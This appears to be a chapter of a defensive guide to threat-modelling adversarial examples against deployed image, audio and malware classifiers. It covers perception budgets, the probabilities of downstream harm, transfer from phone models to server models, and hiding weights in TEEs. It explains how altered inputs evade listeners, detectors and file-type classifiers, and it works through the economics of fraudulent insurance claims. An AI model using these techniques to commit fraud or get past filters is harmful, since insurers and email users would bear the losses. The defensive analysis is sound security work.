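Software may detect changes that people cannot. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) studied systems that identify speakers by voice, such as those some banks use, in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*. They call an altered recording imperceptible if listeners cannot distinguish it from the original, and plausible if trained listeners believe it could have come from a normal source, such as a noisy phone line. Attackers usually need only plausibility, which is also easier to test because it doesn't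 depend on each listener's hearing and headphones.

One classification groups attacks by the controls they evade. An overt attack does not try to get past human listeners. A covert attack gets past the listeners but leaves traces that software can find. A surreptitious attack evades both the listeners and the software.

Simple checks exposed several earlier attacks designed to be imperceptible. One attack hid its changes between 7 and 8 kHz, where people hear less well. Real recording equipment normally weakens those frequencies, so a defender can filter them out without losing much speech. At the attack's full strength, a 7 kHz filter raised the model's accuracy from 31.3% to 79.3%, and a 6.5 kHz filter raised it to 92%.

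Other attacks altered the spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time, just before it entered the model. In the system that Travers and colleagues tested, the spectrogram of any real sound has a mathematical symmetry, which these attacks broke. A one-line check in code detected them. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but only with a larger change and more computation.

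Travers and colleagues also built a surreptitious attack, which limits the change to the spectrogram while it searches for an input that makes the model answer wrongly. For the same loss of accuracy, it halved the change to the spectrogram but increased the change to the sound wave by about a quarter. In a listening test, the 119 accepted participants rated its quieter examples normal almost as often as they did clean recordings.

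The same listeners rated 93.7% of recordings from an earlier attack, which hides commands in songs, as abnormal. Music is unusual in a voice check, even if nobody can make out the command. But the listeners also rated 46% of noisy genuine recordings as abnormal, so a bank that rejected every recording that sounded abnormal would turn away many honest customers.

An altered claim photo can leave similar traces. The model works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, while a phone camera takes photos with millions of pixels. If the garage submits the small image on which it computed the perturbation, the file size alone could reveal the alteration. If it submits a full-size photo, the perturbation has to still work after the app resizes the photo.

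### Visible changes that look ordinary

Many successful alterations are easy to see but look ordinary. A sticker on a stop sign looks like vandalism, and a bird dropping on a car door is a common sight. No pixel budget describes such changes well, because a sticker changes a few pixels a great deal.

In practice, the altered object must still serve the attacker's purpose. Malware authors, in an example from Gilmer and colleagues, can rewrite a file in any way that keeps it working. Spam must still deliver its advertisement, and spammers often create a new image, so there is no original to measure a distance from. For the insurer, the photo must still show the customer's own car with a scratch on it. If the alteration makes the scratch look like a dent to an assessor as well, the claimant has committed ordinary photo fraud.

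Researchers can overestimate how natural altered images look. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that recolour or redraw images without a pixel budget. Altogether, 346 participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed if the average ratings of its altered images and of real images were demonstrably within 0.2 of each other. All six failed. The most convincing attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real images, and it fooled the model in only 8% of attempts. The attack that fooled the model most often, at 92%, had the lowest rating.

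These participants were looking for alterations, and the researchers had chosen a model that resists small changes, so the attacks probably had to make larger ones. A busy assessor might accept more of the images.

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the participants. The attack that participants rated lowest came first in a ranking that combined eight quality measures. Of 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, even the best rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could rate about 3,000 images for roughly $5, but it recognised only 29% of the images from the most convincing attack as altered.

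### Why less knowledge usually means a larger change

An attacker who computes the perturbation on a surrogate pushes some pixel values the wrong way. Let G be the sum of the absolute values of the shipped model's gradient, so that a white-box attacker with budget ε raises the loss by about εG. Suppose that the surrogate gives the right direction for values that make up a share p of G. The rest of the changes lower the loss, so the total rise is

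εpG − ε(1 − p)G = ε(2p − 1)G.

This attacker needs a budget 1/(2p − 1) times as large as the white-box attacker's to achieve the same rise. If p = 0.6, the factor is 5, so a white-box budget of 2/255 becomes 10/255. The calculation is approximate and holds only for small changes, but it shows how a partly wrong gradient makes an attack more visible.

Published results fit this pattern, although they come from different tasks. The white-box figures below are for the bird-photo study's ordinary classifier, which classified 73.72% of unaltered photos correctly. The other column shows Zhao and colleagues' attempts to make commercial vision-language models describe a chosen image, without access to the models' weights. They attacked six models, and the column covers only the three that resisted best. At 8/255, the same attack succeeded 98% of the time on one of the others.

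| Largest change | White-box attack: bird photos still classified correctly | Attack without the weights: success rate on the three most resistant models |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.15% | Not reported |
| 2/255 | 0% | Not reported |
| 4/255 | 0% | At most 20% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 44–51% |
| 16/255 | Not reported | 60–76% |

The white-box attacker defeats the bird classifier with changes of 1/255, which people rarely notice. The attacker without the weights needs changes of 8/255 or more to succeed about half the time against the three most resistant commercial models, and some viewers notice changes of that size. Part of the gap exists because this attacker has to make the model give a chosen description, which is harder than causing any error at all.

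A public-weights attacker can fall anywhere between these cases. The attacker may need little more than the white-box budget if the insurer froze the copied layers, but a larger one if the insurer fine-tuned the model heavily. An auditor therefore protects more against a poorly informed attacker than against a white-box one, but if nobody looks at the photos, the larger change is no disadvantage to the attacker.

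The threat model should include a curve of attack success rate against perturbation budget for each level of attacker knowledge, because a single statement such as "robust at 8/255" doesn't show how the success rate changes with either.

### Setting and checking a budget

1. List everyone and everything that sees the input, before and after the system acts on it. Record what they can compare it with, how long they look, and at what size. If nobody looks and no software checks the input, do not set a visibility budget.

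2. Write down what the altered input still has to do. For the insurer, it must show the customer's car with a scratch that an honest assessor would call a scratch.

3. Choose measures that suit the likely changes. Use the largest pixel change for faint noise over the whole photo, and add a measure of local structure if the photos have large smooth areas. List stickers, crops, shifts and changes of lighting separately.

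4. Make altered versions of the product's own photos at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, for each level of attacker knowledge. Pass them through the real resizing, compression and automatic checks.

5. Show the surviving photos, mixed with unaltered ones, to the people who would see them in practice. First ask what damage each photo shows, and only afterwards whether it looks suspicious. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button in its test of what people recognise, so that lucky guesses do not count as recognition. Record how often people suspect unaltered photos too.

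6. If a viewer could see the original, test pairs as well. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) makes observers choose the distorted image from each pair and sets the threshold of visibility where they are right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty.

7. Do not treat the absence of a significant difference as proof that a change is invisible, because a small study may simply have missed it. Fazlija and colleagues set the acceptable difference in advance and test whether the true difference lies within it. They recommend about 50 participants, at a cost of roughly £215.

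8. Set the budget at the largest change that could plausibly get past the viewers, and round up when studies disagree. An attacker who expects to submit 100 photos may accept that an assessor will recognise some of them, so a change that people notice half the time still belongs inside the budget.

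## Deciding when an error counts as impactful downstream

An altered photo that nobody notices does no damage until another system acts on the model's answer. An error is impactful if it causes that downstream system to do something its owner or users would count as harm. For the insurer, a photo of a scratch can lead to four outcomes:

| Label | What the server does | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | Rejects the claim | The customer, if honest |
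| Scratch | Pays the correct sum | Nobody |
| Dent | Pays €400 too much | The insurer |
| Severe damage | Sends the claim to an assessor | The insurer, which pays for a needless review |

An untargeted attack success rate counts all three wrong labels equally. If an attack changes the label of 80% of scratch photos but only a quarter of the new labels are "dent", at most 20% of the photos can lead to a fraudulent payment.

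### From an 80% success rate to a 25% chance of harm

Even the label "dent" doesn't guarantee a payment. The altered photo has to get through four steps, to which the table gives invented values:

| Step | What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The app accepts the altered photo | 0.9 |
| Survival | The perturbation remains intact after resizing and compression | 0.7 |
| Model error | The model answers "dent" | 0.8 |
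| System action | The server pays before anyone stops it | 0.5 |

Each value is the chance that the step succeeds if all the earlier ones have succeeded, so the chance of harm is their product:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.252.

A supplier who tests only the model would report an attack success rate of 80%, but an altered photo has about a 25% chance of causing an overpayment.

The values must not overlap. If the supplier passed the photos through the app's own resizing before the test, the 80% already accounts for survival. Multiplying by 0.7 as well would count survival twice and understate the risk, which would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%.

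The other steps also affect whether fraud pays. A fraud ring with costs of €10,000 breaks even after 25 claims only if every one succeeds. With a 25.2% chance of success, each claim earns €100.80 on average, and the ring needs about 100 claims. The insurer directly controls the last step. If a stricter rule for new accounts cut that step's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the chance of harm would fall to about 2.5% without any change to the model.

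### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.252)⁵ ≈ 77%.

Attempts are rarely independent, however. Suppose that the value of 0.5 for the last step arises because the server pays half of all customers automatically and sends every claim from the other half to an assessor. A customer in the first half then has a 50.4% chance each time, and a customer in the second half has none. For a customer picked at random, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

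0.5 × (1 − 0.496⁵) ≈ 48%,

and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

Correlation can also make the insurer's worst case more expensive. If a ring submits 100 claims and each succeeds or fails independently, about 25 succeed and the insurer loses around €10,000. If all 100 depend on the same detail of the resizing code, they may succeed or fail together. In that case the average loss is the same, but the insurer has a one-in-four chance of losing €40,000.

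A claimant who tries photos in the app first can also discard the ones that fail. Survival and model error are then almost certain for the photos that reach the server, and the chance of harm rises to 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on their first attempt against the deployed systems they studied, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several wrong inputs. The insurer's server can apply such a lockout to the claims it receives, but it can't count the attempts made on a claimant's phone.

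### Who controls the input?

Researchers disagree about how realistic it is for an attacker to deliver an adversarial example to an on-device model. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues list delivery as an open problem for attackers, who have to manipulate the input or repackage the app with malicious code. They consider both impracticable and detectable once the app is on a user's phone, and conclude that access to a local model does not by itself make the whole system exploitable.

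The objection holds for the skin-cancer app, where an attacker would have to intercept images between the camera and the model on another person's phone. Anyone with that much access could probably change the displayed diagnosis instead.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested an attacker of this kind, who had already broken into the software of small self-driving vehicles. Overwriting the steering commands caused a large, steady deviation and needed almost no computing power. Computing strong adversarial examples while the vehicle was moving also changed its steering but slowed the whole system. An attacker who can overwrite the commands therefore has little reason to compute adversarial examples.

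In other products, the person who controls the input has a reason to fool the model:

| Product | Who supplies the input | Who may want a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer app | The phone's owner | An outsider, who rarely controls the photo |
| Insurance app | The phone's owner | The phone's owner |
| Scanner for forbidden images | The phone's owner, or someone who sends the owner a file | Either of them |
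| Filter for messages or attachments | The sender | The sender |

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) discusses scanners that search the content on a phone for forbidden material and can report matches to the authorities. The paper points out that, unlike antivirus software and ad-blockers, which protect the user, this scanning acts against the user. An owner with something to hide therefore has a motive to evade the scanner, and also controls the files it reads. Knowledgeable adversaries can evade both main scanning methods, which are comparing image fingerprints and classifying images with a machine-learning model.

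Abelson and colleagues also ask whether adversaries could use such a scanner against their opponents, for instance by sending an innocent-looking picture that sets off the recipient's scanner. The phone's owner would then be the victim, as in the skin-cancer example, but here the attacker could easily deliver the input.

A threat model should therefore specify who supplies the input and who is harmed by the error. If they are the same person, as with the skin-cancer app, it also has to describe how an attacker could get an altered input into the app.

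### Following an attachment through Gmail

Email is an extreme case of easy delivery, because anyone can send an attachment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) follows an attack through the whole of Gmail's malware detection. Gmail sends attachments to scanners that specialise in particular file types, and a neural network called Magika helps to identify the type. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the PDF can end up at a scanner that isn't designed to find its kind of malware.

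Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same weights, so the attacker had white-box knowledge of a model that ran only on Google's servers. The researchers fooled Magika 90% of the time by changing at most 13 bytes of a file while keeping it valid.

Besides fooling Magika, the file had to get past a check for known malware, rules based on file names, and older tools that identify file types, and it still had to open on the recipient's computer. With Google's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through the whole pipeline to a second account of their own.

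That demonstration showed that the model's error could cause harm, but not how often. The 90% figure applies only to Magika, and the study gives no success rate for the full pipeline. Some recipients would presumably have been unable or unwilling to open the file, since the attack depended on an unusual file name.

### Stop signs that the car still obeys

Driving research has better measured the difference between a model's errors and their effects. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied printed patterns that hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed the altered signs on the road from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often four detectors found them. They then used these detection rates in a simulated car with complete tracking, planning and control software.

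The five attacks hid the stop sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, averaged over all distances. None made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, in ten runs at each speed.

The highest rate was 71.2%, but an unaltered sign would have scored about 66% by the same calculation, based on the published detection rates. The detector in that test never found the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, yet every miss beyond that distance counted as a success for the attacker.

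The attacks also failed at the distances that mattered. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. In the range just before that, from 15 to 20 metres, one of the attacks left the sign visible in 90.4% of frames. Tracking software remembers a sign until the detector has missed it several times in a row. In one of the tested settings, the number was six. If misses are independent, the chance that six particular frames in a row all miss is

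0.096⁶,

which is less than one in a million.

When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car still had time to stop, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. A moderate improvement in the attack at those distances can change the outcome completely. For one detector, the attack success rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, but at 35 miles per hour the car went from stopping in every run to never stopping.

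The finding that the original attacks caused no violations also depends on the car's settings. With gentler braking and a tracker that discarded signs sooner, one of these attacks caused violations in half of the runs. The simulation also dropped detections at random, one frame at a time. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle could make the detector miss many frames in a row, which would make the tracker more likely to discard the sign.

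#### Commercial cars

The same research group later computed attacks on publicly available surrogate models and tried them on four commercial car models, whose recognition software was secret (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, three times each. The attack always failed in 28 combinations and always succeeded in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks.

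The 6.67% average poorly describes the risk to any particular car. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car model, and owners of that model face an attack that worked every time. One of the two attacks had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so laboratory rates can understate the danger to a product as well as exaggerate it.

Memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars needed to detect a sign for only one second and then kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers hid it for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

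Suppose that the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides it 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

A false sign that fools the car only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The tests took place at 5 miles per hour in a car park, which gave the cars much longer to detect each sign than they would have in traffic. Hiding a sign might be easier at normal speeds.

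The same arithmetic would apply if the insurer asked for three photos of the damage. Suppose the model labels 80% of altered photos "dent" and its errors are independent. A server that pays for a dent only if all three photos get that label would be fooled 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. A server that uses the most expensive of the three labels would be fooled 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, of the time. The two servers use the same model and differ only in a line or two of code. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities in deployed systems often came from the code that combined several models' outputs.

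#### Subtracting the errors that happen anyway

*AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, distinguishes tests on recorded drives from closed-loop tests, in which each decision affects what the car sees next. Closed-loop tests come closer to measuring harm, but even an unattacked car drifts a little from its intended path.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation in an unattacked run from the deviation under attack. An attack counts as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold over several consecutive steps, so that a brief fluctuation isn't mistaken for an effect.

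The insurer can make the same comparison using payments. It should send altered and unaltered photos of the same scratches through a test copy of the whole system, from the app's upload screen to the payment decision. If the server overpays for 30% of the altered photos and 5% of the unaltered ones, the attack accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points.

### When the phone's model helps to fool the server

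The insurer could use the phone's label only to show the customer a quick estimate, and have a larger model on the server examine the photo again and determine the payment. An attacker would then have to fool a model whose weights never leave the server.

That attacker still has the small model from the phone, which may be a much closer surrogate than a public parent model. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) measures how much the small model helps the attacker.

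In one example, a company filters nude images on its servers and also puts a small version of the filter on phones to save bandwidth and protect privacy. An attacker can study the small filter without limit before sending anything to the server. A company may also use one server model in several services, so a single image that fools the model could get past more than one filter.

#### Two games

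Hong and colleagues define the added risk by comparing two games between a defender and an attacker.

In Game A, the defender trains a server model and lets the attacker send it queries. The attacker takes an ordinary photo, alters it, and wins if the server model gets it wrong. The number of queries measures the attacker's effort.

In Game B, the defender also makes a small model for phones and gives the attacker a copy. The attacker still has to fool the server model, and only queries to the server count towards the attacker's effort.

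The increase in vulnerability is

Pr[attacker wins Game B] − Pr[attacker wins Game A].

The defender only has to ensure that releasing the phone model doesn't make the server model easier to fool. It doesn't have to make the server model robust, which researchers have largely failed to do. If the attacker wins Game A almost every time, releasing the phone model can add very little risk, but only because the server model was already so easy to fool.

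One perfect solution is to build the phone model separately, with different data and a different design. The attacker could have built such a model alone, so releasing it doesn't help the attacker. Hong and colleagues reject this as impractical because the defender would have to maintain two complete training systems, and the small model would often be less accurate than one derived from the large model.

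#### Relative fooling rate

To measure transfer from the phone model to the server, Hong and colleagues use the relative fooling rate:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack).

All three accuracies are those of the server model. The attacker computes the transferred examples on the phone model and the direct ones on the server model itself. If the server model is right on 91% of clean photos, 20% of transferred examples and 5% of direct ones, the rate is

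(91 − 20) / (91 − 5) = 71/86 ≈ 0.83.

The phone model therefore gives the attacker 83% of the effect of having the server's weights. This figure is not the share of photos that fool the server. A much more robust server model might correctly classify 65% of transferred examples and 60% of direct ones. Its relative fooling rate would be (91 − 65) / (91 − 60), or 0.84, although most of the attacks would fail. A threat model should therefore state the accuracies as well as the ratio.

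#### What the phone model is worth

Hong and colleagues attacked a server model that had 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 and at most 4,000 queries per photo. Their query attack estimates the server model's gradient from its confidence scores and uses the phone model's gradient as a starting guess. The transfer column below gives the relative fooling rate for a ten-step attack computed on the phone model without querying the server model.

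| What the attacker has | Transfer | Average queries | Success of the query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phone model | – | 3,047 | 28% |
| 8-bit copy of the server model | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| Copy with about half its weights removed | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
| Smaller model trained to imitate the server model | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| MobileNetV2, trained separately | 0.72 | 656 | 87% |
| SqueezeNet, trained separately | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67% |
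| New model with the server model's design | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |

The 8-bit copy made the attack much easier on ImageNet too. On this collection of everyday photos in a thousand categories, it cut the average number of queries from 2,559 to 12 and raised the success rate from 38% to 100%. MobileNetV2 helped much less, with an average of 1,841 queries and a success rate of 57%.

The query averages seem to count each failed attack as 4,000 queries. If so, the 72% of attacks that failed without a phone model contribute 2,880 to the average of 3,047, and the successful ones averaged about 600. The drop from 3,047 to 14 therefore partly reflects the higher success rate.

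MobileNetV2 helped the attacker about as much as the new model in the last row, which represents what an attacker could train without help. Separately trained phone models therefore look fairly safe to release, at least when their training data is public. The researchers trained MobileNetV2 on the same public CIFAR-10 photos as the server model. The insurer's claims photos aren't public, so an attacker who couldn't train a comparable model might gain a good deal from any phone model trained on them.

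For the insurer, a second check by the full-size version of the phone's 8-bit model would barely reduce the chance of harm, because nearly every photo that fools the 8-bit model would fool the full-size one too.

#### Two commercial services

Hong and colleagues also tried two cloud services that build models for customers. With Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the phone and server versions were functionally identical apart from quantization and the software that ran them. Attacks succeeded almost every time, with fewer than 20 queries.

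Against Google's AutoML, by contrast, the query attack succeeded less often with the phone model (20%) than without it (23%). The phone model did raise the relative fooling rate of the one-step transfer attack to 0.14, from between 0.03 and 0.05 with unrelated models, but this was still low. With the ten-step attack, it was no better than the unrelated models.

Hong and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to rounding. The service accepted only images with whole-number colour values, while attacks usually compute fractional ones. Rounding undoes a change from 120 to 120.4, but not one from 120 to 128.

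Rounding is a weak basis for a defence, because an attacker can restrict the search to whole-number changes from the start. The attacker in the AutoML test also lacked confidence scores, because the service returned only the top label, and had only approximate gradients for the phone model, which was in TensorFlow Lite format. Conversion tools published since then recover gradients from most such files. A test with those tools might give a higher rate, unless Google's phone and server models were very different.

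### Making the phone model a worse guide

The obvious remedy is to make the two models less alike in whatever way lets attacks transfer between them. Hong and colleagues compared the models' outputs, internal features and gradients with respect to the input, and found that the similarity of the gradients predicted transfer best. They measured this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

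Their defence, similarity-unpairing, fine-tunes the phone model to lower that number. Write f for the original model, f' for the version that goes on phones and C for the average cosine between their gradients. Training minimises

L(f'(x), y) + λ · C(f, f').

The first term keeps the phone model accurate. The second penalises it for having gradients like the original's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The server model doesn't change. In the main experiments, the extra training took 20 passes through the data, a tenth of what the server model needed.

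The results depend heavily on λ. In a first test on a full-size CIFAR-10 model, λ = 1 cut the query attack's success rate from 100% to 15% and left accuracy at about 91%. The attack still succeeded every time with λ = 0.1, and with λ = 10 it succeeded 97% of the time while accuracy fell to 72%.

The 15% is lower than the 28% that an attacker achieved without the phone model, evidently because the altered gradients misled the attack. But an attacker who realised this could ignore the phone model and return to 28%, so the developer shouldn't claim the lower figure. If training had made the gradients point in roughly opposite directions, an attacker who knew about the defence might even do better by reversing them.

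The defence was less effective on models small enough for a phone. Hong and colleagues put the reduction in transfer at 50–80%, but the results varied widely:

| Phone model | Transfer before and after | Query attack's success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 → 0.31 | 100% → 74% |
| 8-bit copy, ImageNet | 1.00 → 0.91 | 100% → 97% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.76 → 0.35 | 89% → 75% |
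| SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.47 → 0.43 | 67% → 73% |

On ImageNet, the defence raised the average number of queries from 13 to 240 but hardly reduced the attacker's success. The phone model also lost about three percentage points of accuracy. Hong and colleagues suggest that longer training or a higher learning rate might help. SqueezeNet was already a poor surrogate, and the defence made the query attack on the server slightly more successful.

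The order of fine-tuning and quantization also affects accuracy. For the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, fine-tuning after quantization kept accuracy at 91%, while fine-tuning before quantization reduced it to 68%. A developer who adds the defence has to test the final compressed model that runs on the phone.

#### A later test

Hong and colleagues mostly tested attackers who used the released phone model as it was. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested similarity-unpairing on Magika against an attacker who knew about the method. This attacker used the same training objective to make more variants of the released model, then looked for changes that fooled all of them at once.

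When the attacker had only the released model, similarity-unpairing reduced transfer with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker who trained more variants needed far fewer bytes to fool the private model 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defence helps somewhat in limited settings, but that a resourceful attacker can probably get around it.

The same pattern appeared when the private model was simply a retrained version of the public one. An attack that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time when computed on a single substitute model, and about 90% of the time when computed on the private model's own weights. Training more substitutes closed most of the gap.

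Google instead deployed a version of Magika that scrambles its input with a secret key. In tests, an attacker who had trained 512 substitutes needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The key can stay secret because this model runs only on Google's servers. The insurer could do the same with its server model, but not with the one in the app.

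## Choosing whether to hide the weights

Google can keep Magika's key secret because that model runs only on its servers. On a phone, a developer can encrypt the weights, disguise them or run them inside a TEE. These methods are meant to deny the attacker white-box access, but they don't make the model itself harder to fool. Even if they work, the attacker still has the public parent model and whatever the app displays. Hiding the weights can therefore reduce the attacker's success rate, at most, from that of a white-box attacker to that of this weaker attacker.

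### What stays secret, and until when

| Method | What stays secret | When the attacker can see it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the model file | The weights in the app package and in storage | When the app decrypts the file to run it | One decryption each time the model loads |
| Disguise (obfuscate) the weights and keep the key in a TEE | The true weights, unless someone undoes the disguise | The disguised weights are visible whenever the model runs | Extra work in the TEE for every disguised layer |
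| Run the whole model in a TEE | The weights and all intermediate values | Never, unless the TEE itself fails | Often 50 times slower or more |

Encryption adds little overhead because the model runs at its normal speed once the app has decrypted it. But the decrypted weights are then in ordinary memory. Huang and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that the weights may also pass through memory that the app shares with the phone's graphics chip or neural accelerator.

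Some developers obfuscate a model without using a TEE, for example by renaming or rearranging its parts. This slows down anyone trying to read the file, but it does not stop a determined attacker from computing gradients. *MirageNet* (2026) describes stronger designs, in which the phone receives only disguised weights and the TEE holds the secrets needed to correct the results.

### How slow is a TEE?

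*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) cites earlier work for the common estimate that a whole model runs up to 50 times slower in a TEE, but some of the paper's own measurements exceed that. On a desktop computer, three image classifiers ran 37 to 76 times slower in Intel's SGX, a TEE in the main processor, than on an unprotected graphics card. They processed between 1.55 and 7.67 images per second in SGX, compared with between 103 and 495 on the graphics card. For language models, *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that a TEE multiplied the running time by 112, compared with 1.49 for the paper's obfuscation method.

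Much of this gap exists because the TEE has no access to the graphics card. An app that already runs its model on the phone's main processor should lose less.

Newer hardware reduces the gap, but mostly in data centres. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes designs from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA as starting to remove the old limits but not yet widely available. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) write in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that mature TEEs for graphics processors are largely confined to NVIDIA's recent server products.

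The main counterexample for phones is *ASGARD*, which extends a TEE to the accelerator built into existing Arm chips and reports almost no slowdown. Memory can still be a problem for large models. *TZ-LLM* notes that keeping a language model's weights in the TEE's memory on a phone speeds up the model but leaves less memory for everything else.

How much a slowdown matters depends on the product. A video app that needs 30 images per second cannot use a TEE that handles 7. The insurer's app classifies one photo per claim, which takes about two thirds of a second at 1.55 images per second. A phone would probably take longer than Zhang and colleagues' desktop, but a claimant could wait a few seconds. The insurer would also have to check whether phone makers let an outside app run its own code in the TEE.

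### Splitting a trained model

Partitioning is a compromise that keeps part of the model in the TEE and runs the rest on faster, unprotected hardware. Its designers assume that an attacker can learn little more from the exposed part than from the app's answers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails if the developer fine-tuned the model from a public one. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so the exposed layers contain much of what the model learned from private data. The hidden layers, meanwhile, started as public weights. An attacker can therefore rebuild the model in four steps:

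1. Work out the architecture from the exposed layers and the model's answers.
2. Download a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
3. Replace its weights with the exposed private weights wherever these are available, leaving public weights in the gaps.
4. Query the protected app with a small set of images and train the rebuilt model on the answers.

In the experiments, the attacker could make queries amounting to less than 1% of the training data and saw only the top label. The label-only output matches the 24 popular apps that Zhang and colleagues checked, none of which returned confidence scores.

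The experiments covered five ways of splitting a model. Stealing accuracy is the share of test images that the rebuilt model classifies correctly. In the fully hidden baseline, the attacker also starts from the public model and uses the same number of queries, but has no private weights. In the table below, the two middle columns are for ResNet18, a common image classifier, and the last column averages 12 combinations of model and dataset.

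| What the TEE protects | CIFAR-10, ten labels | UTKFace, four labels | Average, relative to fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 90.78% | 4.28 |
| The output layer | 87.55% | 85.65% | 3.92 |
| The first four layers | 93.94% | 84.65% | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 64.99% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 76.43% | 3.76 |
| The non-linear layers, with the other layers disguised | 91.58% | 89.42% | 4.28 |
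| Everything | 19.88% | 45.41% | 1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as stealing accuracy of 3.76 to 3.92 times the fully hidden baseline with the defences, and 4.24 times with no protection. Their detailed results are a little worse for the defences. Two of the five exceed 3.92, and one offers no protection on average.

The ratios depend heavily on the number of labels. On UTKFace, which has four, even the unprotected model gives a ratio of only 2, because an attacker without private weights is right 45% of the time. The insurer's model also has four labels, so the UTKFace accuracies are a better guide for it than a fourfold increase.

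Hiding more of the model helps only when little is left outside the TEE. To reduce theft to the level achieved by hiding the whole model, developers would have to keep an average of 82% to 95% of the computation in the TEE, depending on the method. The amount needed was also hard to predict. For one network, the method that hides the layers nearest the output had to keep 39% of the computation in the TEE on two datasets and 100% on the other two. A developer would have to run the attack on each new model to find a safe setting, and would often find that partitioning saves nothing.

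### Training the private parts separately

TEESlice, the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, splits the model before training it:

1. Take a public model as the backbone and never train its weights on private data.
2. Connect nearby backbone layers with small additional networks, called slices. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into.
3. Train the slices on the private data, together with a number for each slice that measures its importance.
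4. Remove the least important slices and retrain the rest. Repeat this as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of the original model's.
5. Put the remaining slices in the TEE, along with the backbone's non-linear operations. The graphics card does the backbone's heavy multiplications.

Splitting the model before training keeps private data from influencing the exposed weights, so an attacker who copies them gets a file that was already available for download. No choice of layers can guarantee this when a developer trains first and splits later.

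The intermediate values that pass between the TEE and the graphics card also need protection, since they depend on the slices. The TEE adds a random number to each value before sending it out. Suppose the value is 7, the random number is 50 and the backbone's weight is 3. The graphics card receives 57 and returns 171. The TEE subtracts 3 × 50 = 150 and gets 21, which is 3 × 7. The real system does this arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime, so the masked value reveals nothing about the original.

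Someone has to compute the 150 in advance, and each random number is safe to use only once. The paper's reviewers worried that a heavily used app would run out of them. Zhang and colleagues reply that the app can request more from the developer, although this adds work that the speed tests don't include.

TEESlice reduced stealing accuracy to 1.23 times the fully hidden baseline. With 50 to 30,000 queried images, attackers were no more successful against TEESlice than against a fully hidden model, within statistical error. The protected models lost little accuracy on average, but ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred labels, fell from 79.94% to 76.79%.

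#### The tenfold saving

The tenfold reduction is in computation inside the TEE, compared with other ways of splitting a model that are set up to be as secure as hiding everything. TEESlice does 4.95% of its computation there on average. Zhang and colleagues report 42.28% to 95.42% for the others, roughly 9 to 19 times as much. They also report a lower figure, 16.51%, for hiding the layers nearest the output to stop attackers from learning whether an image was in the training data. The reduction compared with that design is only about threefold.

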